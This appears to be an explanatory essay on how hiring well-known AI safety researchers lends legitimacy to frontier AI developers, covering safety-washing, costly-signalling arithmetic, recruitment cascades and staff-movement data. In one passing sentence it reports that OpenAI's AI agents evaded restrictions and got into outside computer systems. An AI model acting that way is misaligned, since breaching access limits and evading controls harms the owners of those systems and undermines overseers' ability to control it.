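# Prominent safety researchers as a source of legitimacy for frontier AI developers

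## Safety researchers, AI developers and the people who judge them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They employ safety researchers, who work to understand or reduce serious harm from AI systems, including the complete loss of human control over them. When a well-known safety researcher joins one of these companies, the two sides make a bargain that they rarely state openly. The researcher gets access to unreleased models, computing power and decision-makers, along with a chance to influence what the company does. The company gets expertise and a better reputation, since people who already trusted the researcher now have some reason to think better of the company.

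In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) explained what he hoped to achieve by joining: "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He had no guarantee of influence, whereas any gain in OpenAI's reputation began the day the news came out. He evidently had that gain in mind too, because he added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

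### The work, and who becomes known for it

A developer trains a model on vast amounts of text and other data, trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, tests it, and decides whether and how to release it. Safety researchers work at several of these stages. Some try to make models pursue what their users and developers intend, which the field calls alignment. Others test models for dangerous abilities before release, try to break their safeguards, or build ways to monitor models in use.

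This work is hard to separate from ordinary product development. Christiano's best-known contribution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. He developed it as a safety researcher, but Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* describes it as a key technique for training large language models, so it also helped to make the products. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) mocked this closeness by asking listeners to picture Exxon, Shell and Greenpeace as members of one "fossil fuel community" who all go to the same parties. The joke is a bit unfair to researchers who think they can only study the most capable models at the companies that build them. Still, the closeness makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a safety researcher at a developer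 is restraining the company or helping it advance.

Researchers become prominent in several ways, and Christiano's career includes most of them. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) introduces him through his foundational work on human feedback at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center he founded, and his time as a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation under two administrations. The article also quotes his public warning that AI could soon escape human control. Standing among peers is harder to convey in a news story. It depends on whether other researchers build on someone's papers and trust their judgement enough to follow it when choosing a job.

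These credentials probably do not count equally with everyone. A government post matters to a legislator, while a graduate student may care far more about the technique. Public warnings are also a credential, because a researcher who has criticised the industry for years seems unlikely to keep quiet. Hiring such a critic may therefore reassure people more than hiring someone friendly to the industry.

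### Four kinds of post

Equally prominent safety researchers can have very different amounts of power, depending on their jobs. An ordinary employee runs experiments, writes up results and argues with colleagues, but managers decide what happens next. The head of a safety team controls a budget and some hiring, attends meetings where executives discuss releases, and often becomes the person the press associates with safety work. Executives can still overrule the team head or give the team too little computing power.

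A board member supervises the executives and may hold decision rights, meaning formal power to approve, delay or block a training run or a release. For example, Cadena 3 reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its nonprofit board, makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. That is much more power than a team head has, but each committee member is only one member of the group, and board members depend heavily on what management chooses to show them. One person can hold seats with different powers. TuttoTech notes that Christiano also attends the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the business itself, as an observer without a vote.

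An outside adviser keeps another job and gives opinions when the company asks. Advisers usually have no decision-making power and see only what the company shares, but they have less to lose if they speak up in public. Readers who see a headline that a famous researcher has "joined" a developer can hardly tell which of these jobs the person has taken, and they may trust the developer about as much in each case.

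### What legitimacy means

The company gains what sociologists call legitimacy. Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defines this as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an organisation acts in a "desirable, proper, or appropriate" way by the standards of the society around it. *Legitimacy as Social Infrastructure*, a 2025 review of writing on health and technology, finds that his definition still underlies most theory in organisation studies. For an AI developer, legitimacy is outsiders' belief that the company's conduct is acceptable and that it may be left to carry on.

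Legitimacy is a perception, so a company can have more or less of it than it deserves. It is also different from popularity, since someone can dislike OpenAI and still think it has every right to go on training models. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a handbook chapter that Suchman co-wrote, recommends dropping the word "desirable" from the definition because it invites confusion with status and reputation. According to the chapter, the practical benefit of legitimacy is freedom of action, because people largely leave legitimate organisations alone, while organisations whose legitimacy is in dispute face close monitoring and have fewer choices.

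Pragmatic legitimacy, one of three kinds Suchman identified, comes from the audience's own interests. A law firm that saves hundreds of hours with a chatbot has a reason to accept the chatbot's developer, whatever the firm's partners think about the long-term dangers of AI.

Moral legitimacy comes from the judgement that an organisation is doing the right thing. An official grants it, for example, by approving of a developer because it put a respected safety researcher on the committee that can stop a release. A prominent hire mostly supplies this kind of legitimacy. *Six Recommendations to Build Legitimacy for Translational Research Organizations*, a guide for medical research bodies, divides Suchman's category of moral legitimacy by source: results, sound procedures, a structure suited to the job, and the credibility and appeal of an organisation's leaders. A developer relies on procedure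 when it publishes its safety tests, on structure when it sets up an oversight committee, and on personal credibility when it hires a famous researcher. It may lose that credibility when the researcher resigns.

An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted and no longer ask whether it should exist. Lawmakers treat AI developers this way when they debate how to test frontier models without asking whether private companies should build them at all. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion article about the international meeting at Bletchley Park in England, attacks this assumption. It quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. The article argues that governments which certify such models will only help their makers hide behind the certificate.

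In their review, Deephouse and colleagues note that organisations have long sought legitimacy by sharing directors with respected bodies and collecting outside endorsements, and that Toronto non-profits with more endorsements and institutional ties survived longer. They also describe work by Haack, Pfarrer and Scherer on "legitimacy spillover", in which the public judges something unfamiliar, such as the United Nations' corporate responsibility scheme, by how it feels about the organisations that have signed up. A researcher's reputation could plausibly spill over onto an AI developer in the same way. But AI companies differ from charities and corporate pledges, so this remains an argument from analogy until someone measures the effect.

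### Three audiences

The people whose opinions matter most to a developer are regulators (including legislators), potential recruits, and the public. They each want to know something about the company that they cannot see for themselves.

Regulators want to know whether the company would hold back a model if its own tests went badly. They can read its published policies and sometimes examine a model directly, as when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation takes part in US evaluations of frontier models before release. But they cannot observe the internal debate about the release date or learn which results were left out of the report. A company's good reputation may also make regulators less careful. Deephouse and colleagues note that regulators may give some prominent and reputable organisations only pro forma scrutiny, in which case official approval mostly reflects their existing reputation.

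A recruit choosing between two developers wants to know whether the safety team gets the computing power it needs and whether management has ever changed a plan because the team objected. Interviews will not settle this, because future colleagues are on their best behaviour and the most useful evidence is confidential until after the recruit signs a contract. To the recruit, a respected researcher who already works at one of the developers seems to have checked these things.

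The public mostly wants to know whether the technology will hurt them and whether anyone inside the company would call for a halt. Few people could assess the technical evidence even if a company published all of it, so they rely on news coverage. In Leigh Tost's psychological model, as summarised by Deephouse and colleagues, most individual judgements of legitimacy are quick and passive. People accept the cues around them until an event or an open dispute gives them reason to think harder. A familiar researcher's name is a convenient cue as long as nothing goes wrong. Cadena 3 describes growing scrutiny of OpenAI after its AI agents evaded restrictions and got into outside computer systems, which suggests that the company is past that stage. Already suspicious audiences will presumably ask for more than a name.

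Christiano himself thinks the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But much of what all three audiences most want to know can't yet be verified externally.

### Safety-washing

Critics use the word "safetywashing" for reassurance about safety that a company has not earned. Scholl's *Safetywashing* (July 2022) brought the term to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, though people in AI ethics had probably been using it in conversation for some years. Lizka Vaintrob published a fuller account, *Beware safety-washing* (January 2023), having noticed Scholl's post only after drafting it. It defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that a company gives safety high priority, when this is not so. The term is modelled on greenwashing. For example, hotels that ask guests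 to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet also save on laundry, and guests leave with a better opinion of the hotel than its environmental record may justify.

*Beware safety-washing* describes a tactic that almost exactly matches the hiring of a prominent safety researcher. A company starts or enlarges a safety team, features it in the media or in conversations with people who worry about safety, and gives it little power. Hardly anyone outside the company can see that the team lacks power. Other tactics include choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient, using the word "safety" for other things the public might want from an AI system, and spreading the idea that worries about AI are crazy. Vaintrob concedes that some of these might still be better than doing nothing, which seems right for a weak safety team. But the publicity may lead people to take jobs at a harmful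 company because they do not know about the harm, and a company that already has public approval has less reason to pay for real safety work.

The comparison with greenwashing is imperfect because outsiders can, at least in principle, measure a factory's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how well a developer is handling the risk of losing control of an AI system. An accusation of "safety-washing" can therefore become a way of expressing dislike for a company's research methods. The AlgoSoc article comes close to this. It dismisses the safety methods that technology companies develop in-house, including the work of OpenAI's superalignment team, as a "safety veneer", on the grounds that safe software depends on the whole setting in which people use it and cannot be programmed into the model. If that is correct, even a sincere and well-funded team would give false comfort. Its members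 could reasonably reply that this is a disagreement about method and that nobody has misled anybody.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later applied the word more narrowly, to benchmarks rather than hiring. Benchmarks are the standard tests on which developers report their models' scores. For each of 26 chat models, the researchers combined the results of ordinary ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that they class as a test of alignment. They count anything below 40% as low. Even without intending to deceive anyone, a company could therefore train a larger model, see its "alignment" score rise, and report progress on safety when it had mainly built a more capable model.

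### Three claims that people run together

When critics accuse a company of safety-washing over a prominent hire, they usually make three claims: that the company hired the researcher for show, that the hire reassures people whatever the company intended, and that the reassurance is false because the company behaves worse than those people believe.

A developer's motive for hiring a safety researcher doesn't settle whether the hire reassures people, or whether they are right to be reassured. Suppose a chief executive sincerely wants a stronger safety team and hires a famous researcher to run it, but a year later cuts short the testing of a new model because a competitor has released one first. The reassurance is false even though the motive was good. Or suppose the executive only wanted good press, but the researcher is stubborn and gets a dangerous release delayed. The company then deserves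 some of the trust it wanted. A hire for show can also fail to reassure anyone. Ashforth and Gibbs (1990) warned in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* that organisations which chase legitimacy risk "protesting too much" and seeming manipulative.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. To prove a motive, one would want to know what executives told each other before making the offer, which rarely becomes public. To measure the effect, one would ask regulators, recruits or voters what they believe and whether the hire changed it. Judging whether the reassurance is false means comparing those beliefs with what the company does, for example whether it gives the researcher decision rights and what happens when the researcher uses them.

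Lent credibility is the trust an audience gives a company because a researcher the audience respects works there. Unearned credibility is the part of that trust that the company's conduct does not justify. Neither depends on motive, though critics tend to argue about it. A regulator who relaxes a rule because a famous researcher works at a company makes the same mistake whether or not anyone at the company meant to cause it.

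## What a hire can tell an outsider

A regulator who hears that a famous safety researcher has joined an AI developer can roughly estimate how much the news should change their mind by considering how much more likely careful developers are than careless ones to make such a hire. If careless developers do it nearly as often, the hire is weak evidence that the developer is careful, however good the researcher is.

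### Signals that cost something

This way of thinking comes from Spence's (1973) economics paper *Job Market Signaling*, which considers employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. They can see some things that the applicant can change, such as education, and Spence called these signals. Education separates good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less money, time or effort to get it. Otherwise all applicants face the same choice and make it the same way, so the employer can't tell them apart.

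In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if they studied, so they take the wage of 1 instead. More productive workers keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, so they study. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct, and the same happens with any threshold between 1 and 2.

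Spence also showed that people may all keep acquiring a qualification even when it carries no information. Suppose there are equal numbers of each kind of worker, and the employer pays 1.5 (the average worth of a worker) to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. After the cost of studying, the less productive worker keeps 1.1 and the more productive one keeps 1.3. Both amounts are more than 1, so they both study and the employer learns nothing. The same could happen with famous safety researchers. If every frontier developer employs a few, an outsider learns nothing from their presence, but a company without any would look bad.

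A hire can also be better evidence of some qualities than of others. A developer that does interesting safety research will find it easier to attract a well-known researcher, so the hire is probably some evidence of the quality of the research. It is poor evidence of whether the company would delay a release on that researcher's advice, which regulators care more about.

Some evidence on how famous scientists act as signals comes from biotechnology. In *Conveying Quality and Value in Emerging Industries*, Higgins, Stephan and Thursby (2011) studied firms going public. A Nobel laureate's affiliation was a powerful signal of a firm's value in the earlier of two periods but not in the later one, and they concluded that investors look at different things as they learn and an industry matures. Colombo, Meoli and Vismara tried to separate the pure signal from the practical benefits of a prestigious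 affiliation. In their study of biotech share offerings, a tie to a prestigious university was a stronger signal when the firm's own scientists had weaker reputations. By analogy, an AI developer would gain most from its first respected safety researcher and less from its tenth. But share prices only reflect what investors believed about a firm's value, not whether they thought it would be willing to stop.

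### *Decoding Intentions*

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied costly signalling to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define costly signals as statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. The report describes four ways a signal can be costly, which can help classify a prominent hire.

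A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as announcing that a researcher can stop a release. It accepts sunk costs when it pays at the start, for example by building testing facilities. Installment costs fall due later, such as computing power the company must give a safety team every quarter. Reducible costs come up front, but the company can earn them back. A researcher's salary is mostly a reducible cost, because the work may also improve the product, as Christiano's work on human feedback did. A company can therefore send the signal of a hire with no commitments attached at little net cost.

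Under Spence's condition, an expensive hire signals that a company is careful only if a careless company would be less willing to pay for it. But careful and careless companies can both easily afford a salary.

The report's case study of private companies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a system card, a document about the model's risks and test results. Imbrie and his co-authors thought that researchers had received the card well but that it had been less successful as a broader signal of commitment to safety. They attributed this to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", but its success pushed competitors to speed up or get round their own safety reviews, and Google created a "green lane" for faster releases. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company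 had released something similarly capable. The authors classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and judged that the delay made its commitment to safety more credible.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was publicly comparing a company she helped to oversee with its competitor.

A more recent delay is harder to interpret. On 7 April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. Selected technology partners got access first so that they could strengthen their defences. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the announcement and that two months later the company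 added some guardrails and put the model on sale. If the restraint raised the valuation, the gain may have covered its cost, and a careless company might have done the same thing for the money. But Anthropic may also have delayed the release to develop the guardrails. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic expected to lose by waiting when it made the decision.

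CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional, and ChatGPT is a good example. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking past explicit commitments and considering the "natural" signals that organisations give off in their ordinary work. For a prominent hire, that means paying less attention to the announcement and more to how the company treats the researcher over the next year or two.

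### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer is careful, meaning that it would hold back a model if its own tests went badly. Imagine 100 such developers, 40 careful and 60 careless. If 90% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones hire a famous safety researcher, that makes 36 companies in each group. Half of the companies with a famous researcher are therefore careful, so an outsider who learns of the hire should raise their estimate from 40% to 50%.

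A more trusting observer thinks that only 10% of careless companies would make the hire. This observer counts 36 careful companies and 6 careless ones, and so is 86% confident that the developer is careful. If the true rate among careless companies is 60%, the observer should be only 50% confident. The hire has then raised the observer's confidence by 46 points, from 40% to 86%, when it justified a rise of only 10. The other 36 points are unearned credibility, and any good the researcher does inside the company has to be weighed against them.

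The outsider has misjudged what careless companies do, and the mistake can last a long time. Employers in Spence's model eventually learn how productive their workers are, which corrects wrong beliefs about how education relates to productivity. The outsider may never get that correction, because a careless developer can go years without a visible accident.

Now suppose the post carries formal power to block a release, and 50% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones grant that power. Then 20 careful companies and 3 careless ones grant it, so seeing the grant alone raises an outsider's belief that the company is careful from 40% to 87%. Fewer careful companies grant this power than make an ordinary hire, but the grant is much better evidence because careful companies are ten times as likely as careless ones to make it, compared with only one and a half times as likely for the ordinary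 hire.

There is good reason to expect a large difference of this kind, because a careful company would have held back a dangerous model anyway and so gives up little by letting someone else insist on it. A careless company expects to lose releases that it wanted. This again meets Spence's condition that the better type gives up less by sending the signal.

The 5% figure depends on the power being real. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, an article about a 2026 New Yorker investigation, relays a former OpenAI researcher's claim that Altman, the company's chief executive, tended to set up governance structures that constrained him "on paper" and later manoeuvre around them. This is one critic's view, reported second-hand, but the possibility would change the calculation a lot. If 30% of careless companies would grant a power they expected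 to get round, 18 of them would do so alongside the 20 careful companies, and belief would reach only 53%.

### Ten researchers and one acceptance

The researcher also has to accept the job. This ought to help the outsider judge the company, since someone who knows the field well would presumably avoid a company they thought reckless. Unfortunately, the company needs only one researcher to accept, even if others turn it down.

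Suppose there are ten suitable researchers, and each would independently join a careless company with probability 20% and a careful one with probability 50%. The chance that all ten refuse the careless company is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one joins 89% of the time. For a careful company the figure is 99.9%. An outsider who starts with a 40% belief that the company is careful should therefore raise it to only about 43% after learning only that at least one of the ten has joined. If the outsider had picked one of the ten in advance and that person accepted an offer, the belief could rise to 63%.

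The difference comes from refusals that nobody hears about, since the company can put out the same press release however many people turned it down first. If the company makes one offer at a time and stops at the first yes, belief should rise to 63% when its first choice accepts, rise to 51% when its second choice does, and fall slightly to 39% when its third choice does.

These figures assume that the researchers decide independently, so once we know how careful the company is, one person's answer doesn't help us predict another's. That isn't very realistic, because safety researchers know each other, read the same posts and hear from the same former employees. At the opposite extreme, if all ten act on the same information and give the same answer, at least one joins a careless company only 20% of the time. Seeing someone join then takes belief back up to 63%, because the company can no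 longer search for the one researcher who disagrees with the rest.

Shared information has a drawback, though. If the ten all think alike, their ten acceptances are no better evidence than one, and they may all be wrong for the same reason, such as having trusted the same executive. Their judgments are probably neither identical nor fully independent, so a developer with a dozen admired researchers has less independent backing than the number of names suggests.

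The 50% and the 20% could also be the wrong way round. Some researchers may prefer a careless company because they think they can do more good there. If many of them join to do good without endorsing the company, as Christiano did when he took his OpenAI board seat, outsiders are wrong to treat an acceptance as a character reference, and a hire could even count slightly against the company.

### Does staying show more than joining?

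One reply is that this underrates what researchers learn on the inside. After two years at a developer, a researcher has seen test results that outsiders never see and knows whether anyone listened when the safety team objected. If they could easily get another job, their choice to stay should be better evidence than their original decision to join.

This is partly right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of researchers at careful companies and 40% of those at careless ones resign in protest within two years. If the hire justified a 50% belief that the company is careful, an outsider should raise that to 60% if the researcher hasn't resigned in protest after two years, and lower it to 20% if the researcher has. The resignation is stronger evidence because most researchers stay at either kind of company.

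Confidentiality limits what an outsider can learn from a researcher's decision to stay. The researcher may have excellent evidence, but the outsider sees only that the researcher still works there. A researcher who stayed because management postponed a launch looks the same as one who stayed because the models are interesting. Insiders who speak openly may also face retaliation. Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that after her CSET report came out, Altman started lying to other board members to get her removed (reported in Fortune, 2024). The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* repeats a similar account from the New Yorker, which relied on an unnamed source. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If Toner is right, criticism in a policy report was enough to put a director's seat at risk, and an ordinary employee has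 even less protection.

Equity, meaning shares in the employer, gives researchers a reason to stay regardless of what they have seen. It can also keep people quiet after they leave. In 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares former employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about it. Piper then reported that his signature was on the relevant documents, and OpenAI later indicated that it would end the practice.

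Suppose money and loyalty to colleagues halve both resignation rates, to 5% at careful companies and 20% at careless ones. If a researcher stays for two years, an outsider's estimate of the probability that the company is careful now rises only from 50% to 54%. A protest resignation still lowers it to 20%, because it remains four times as likely at a careless company. These pressures therefore mainly weaken staying as evidence of care, and leave a protest resignation about as informative as before. But if they also make people leave quietly, outsiders may mistake a protest for an ordinary change of job.

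Researchers also change their minds. Someone might arrive worried and decide after two years that the company's approach is reasonable. They may have seen good evidence, in which case outsiders should take the new view seriously. Or they may have been influenced by colleagues who already believed it and by owning shares that would lose value if it were false. They may not know which it was. Staying is therefore some evidence that the company is careful, but it is weaker than the objection suggests unless the researcher can explain in public what changed their mind.

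### What to look for

To learn from a hire, an outsider should look for facts that a careless company would find hard to produce. The best place to start is the post's written terms on what the researcher can block and who can overrule or dismiss them.

A record of using the power is even better evidence. If a developer postponed a profitable release because the researcher objected, and outsiders can confirm both the objection and the delay, that is close to the kind of signal that Imbrie and his co-authors saw in Anthropic's decision about Claude. An unused power is ambiguous, because there may have been no reason to use it, or the researcher may have known that it wouldn't work.

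Resources also matter, if outsiders can check them. A pledge of computing power, like the one OpenAI made to its superalignment team, becomes informative when the company publishes how much the team actually received.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on public evidence and separated a safety team's existence from its power. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, received a point for advancing safety research because it had produced a benchmark on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. It received no point for empowering its trust and safety teams, even though it had launched a Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab. Stability AI, which makes image generators, also missed that point because its outside partnerships did not clearly give its team any power. A low score may only mean that a company has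 published little, but outsiders shouldn't credit a safety team with powers they have no evidence of.

The contract would help an outsider interpret a researcher's silence or decision to stay. The outsider would need to know whether the researcher owns shares, whether they can criticise the company after leaving without losing money, and whether they can say publicly that management overruled them. A company could publish all of these terms on the day it announces the hire. It has no reason to name the people who turned the job down, so outsiders will usually learn about refusals only if those researchers disclose them.

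## How known researchers attract other recruits

Recruits and regulators can both read too much into a prominent hire, but a recruit who makes this mistake goes on to help the company build models, and their decision to join may persuade someone else to do the same.

### From one hire to the next

A student finishing a doctorate on AI safety may have offers from a developer and a university. If a researcher whose papers the student admires then joins the developer, the move is evidence about the work there, because the researcher could have gone almost anywhere and presumably expects good models, enough computing power and worthwhile problems.

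The student would also gain a mentor. This benefit doesn't depend on the company being careful, since a good supervisor at a reckless company can still teach someone how to run an experiment. But it lasts only as long as the mentor stays and has time for junior colleagues.

Some people who worry about AI think nobody should work for the companies building it, and a student who joins one may have to keep defending the choice to friends who hold this view. Defending it is easier once a respected researcher has made the same choice, because anyone who condemns the student has to condemn the researcher too.

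When a respected researcher joins a developer, others can feel that joining is acceptable, and their decisions can then influence more people. Suppose five friends would each take a job at the developer once enough people they respect, including each other, work there. The first friend needs to see one such person there, the second needs two, and so on up to five. If one famous researcher joins, the first friend follows, then the second, until all five have joined. A newcomer now sees six people who apparently judged the company acceptable, although five of them were mostly copying others. If the first friend had needed to see two people, the famous researcher would have joined alone.

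Colleagues sometimes move in quick succession. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues went there shortly afterwards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. They may have gone because of him, or all three may have liked what Anthropic was offering. None of them was known mainly for safety work, so if Jumper did attract the others, a famous researcher can draw colleagues without a reputation for safety.

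A safety reputation can also attract people who don't work on safety. An engineer working to make models more capable may feel better about the job if respected colleagues are studying the dangers. Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, the early stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Anthropic's reputation for prioritising safety was part of what drew him there in 2026. He resigned later that year, saying neither company was acting responsibly.

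This account comes from one person in a minor outlet, and a company's reputation depends on more than the names of its researchers. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Anthropic has pitched itself as the more responsible developer since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. Still, if the account is right, a reputation for safety helped recruit someone whose work made models more capable.

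### The 80,000 Hours career review

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, published its review of jobs at frontier AI companies in June 2023. In May 2024 it decided to revise the review, and the new version came out that August. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that events in the intervening year had made them more concerned about working for these companies, and that they also wanted to explain why they still thought some people should do it.

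The current text of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes several of those events, all at OpenAI. The nonprofit board fired Altman in autumn 2023, but he regained control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. Senior members of the superalignment team left, reportedly without receiving the share of computing power OpenAI had publicly promised them. The company had also used financial pressure to stop departing employees from criticising it.

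The review's recommendation is "it's complicated". It says some jobs in safety research, governance and information security are probably among the most valuable anywhere, partly because a researcher inside a developer may have stronger models and collaborators and more computing power. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs, including work on more powerful models, marketing, fundraising and sales, unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about them. It argues that most of the company's jobs speed up the development of powerful AI and leave less time to make it safe.

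80,000 Hours also warns applicants about relying on what a company's staff say about it. Managers and employees will describe the good the company does, and most will be honest, but they are the people who believed in it enough to join and stay. The same is true of a famous mentor who works there. The review recommends looking instead at large expenditures, corporate deals and other costly investments.

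Some companies have reportedly suggested other jobs to people who applied to work on catastrophic risks. An applicant might come because of a well-known safety researcher and end up on a product team. The researcher's name would then have helped the company hire someone for work the researcher may not approve of.

### The argument over the job board

A job listing has less room for these reservations than a review, and its presence on a selective board is itself a recommendation. In a July 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve this help. Raemon also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic but thought the case was less clear.

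Raemon accepted that a few people might do good work at OpenAI if they understood its internal politics and kept their own judgement under pressure. Such people would probably hear about the job through friends, whereas a job board mostly reaches people who know less. Raemon also doubted that a new safety team should restore OpenAI's standing, because the company could do just enough to make the team look good.

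The manager of the job board replied to Raemon's post that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe. He said the board recommended particular jobs without endorsing the employer, and that it had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Others argued that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better if someone who cared about safety got them.

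The manager and Raemon also disagreed about whether to believe OpenAI's job descriptions. The manager would trust a safety team's description of its purpose unless its published research didn't match. Raemon guessed there was about a 60% chance that one job advertised as alignment work was really capability work. An applicant reading the job board would have had even less information than Raemon did.

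Another participant asked who would learn anything from the listing, since anyone qualified to do safety research at OpenAI had surely heard of the company. The listing could change their mind only by making the job look more respectable. Information security was a possible exception, since a good specialist might never have thought of applying. This seems to be the best argument against listing the research jobs, though it also means that OpenAI would lose few applicants if the jobs were removed, unless applicants care much about the job board's approval.

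80,000 Hours changed the wording of its disclaimers after the discussion. It now says in its FAQ that it endorses "the role, not the organisation", but that readers should take a listing as a "positive signal". It acknowledges that someone who works for a harmful organisation may unintentionally signal support for it. When the employer and type of job are familiar, staff normally spend less than a minute on the details of each vacancy. That may be long enough to tell a safety job from a sales job, but staff can't establish in that time whether the team will get its computing power.

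80,000 Hours' job board has since focused more on AI, and in July 2026 it stopped posting senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) reports that about 88% of the board's users since the previous year's change of focus had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI. The 88% figure doesn't show how many users read a listing as approval of the employer. One participant in the 2024 argument suggested a survey on that question, and said that a result below 10% would make the existing approach look much better.

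### What the staff figures can show

In January 2026 Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team and led work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems. At Anthropic she reports to Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 after criticising its priorities. The reporting line alone doesn't establish whether she joined in order to work for him.

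Larger data sets show that many people have made similar moves. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used public LinkedIn profiles to compare how long people stayed at several companies. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, against 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse.

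Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in keeping staff was therefore only two percentage points, even though many more people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way. Part of that imbalance may come from the companies' difference in size. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and 1% of each company's engineers moved to the other, five would join Anthropic for every one who joined DeepMind. SignalFire said it expected some of the imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable startup and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. It credited Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible work and a product developers liked, and did not mention safety.

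The firm's next report, SignalFire (2026), gives no retention figures for individual companies. It describes frontier developers becoming more like ordinary large technology companies, with bigger sales, finance and legal staffs. That change may weaken whatever appeal they had as unusual places to work.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these workers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

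A ratio of arrivals to departures depends heavily on growth. Zeki put annual growth in these jobs at 152% for Anthropic and 27% for DeepMind. Suppose each company starts a year with 100 such employees and loses ten. To grow at those rates, Anthropic must hire 162 people and DeepMind 37, which gives ratios of 16.2 and 3.7. Anthropic would look more than four times as attractive even though employees were equally likely to leave either company. Growth can partly reflect attractiveness, because a company that people want to join can hire faster, but it also depends on having the money to pay them.

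The effects of pay and equity are harder to separate from those of reputation. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research. Nearly as many of those who left went to Meta as to Anthropic, although 80,000 Hours, in its review, singled out Meta as the leading developer that had not expressed concern about catastrophic risks.

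People also move in other directions. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes Noam Shazeer leaving Google for OpenAI and a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI.

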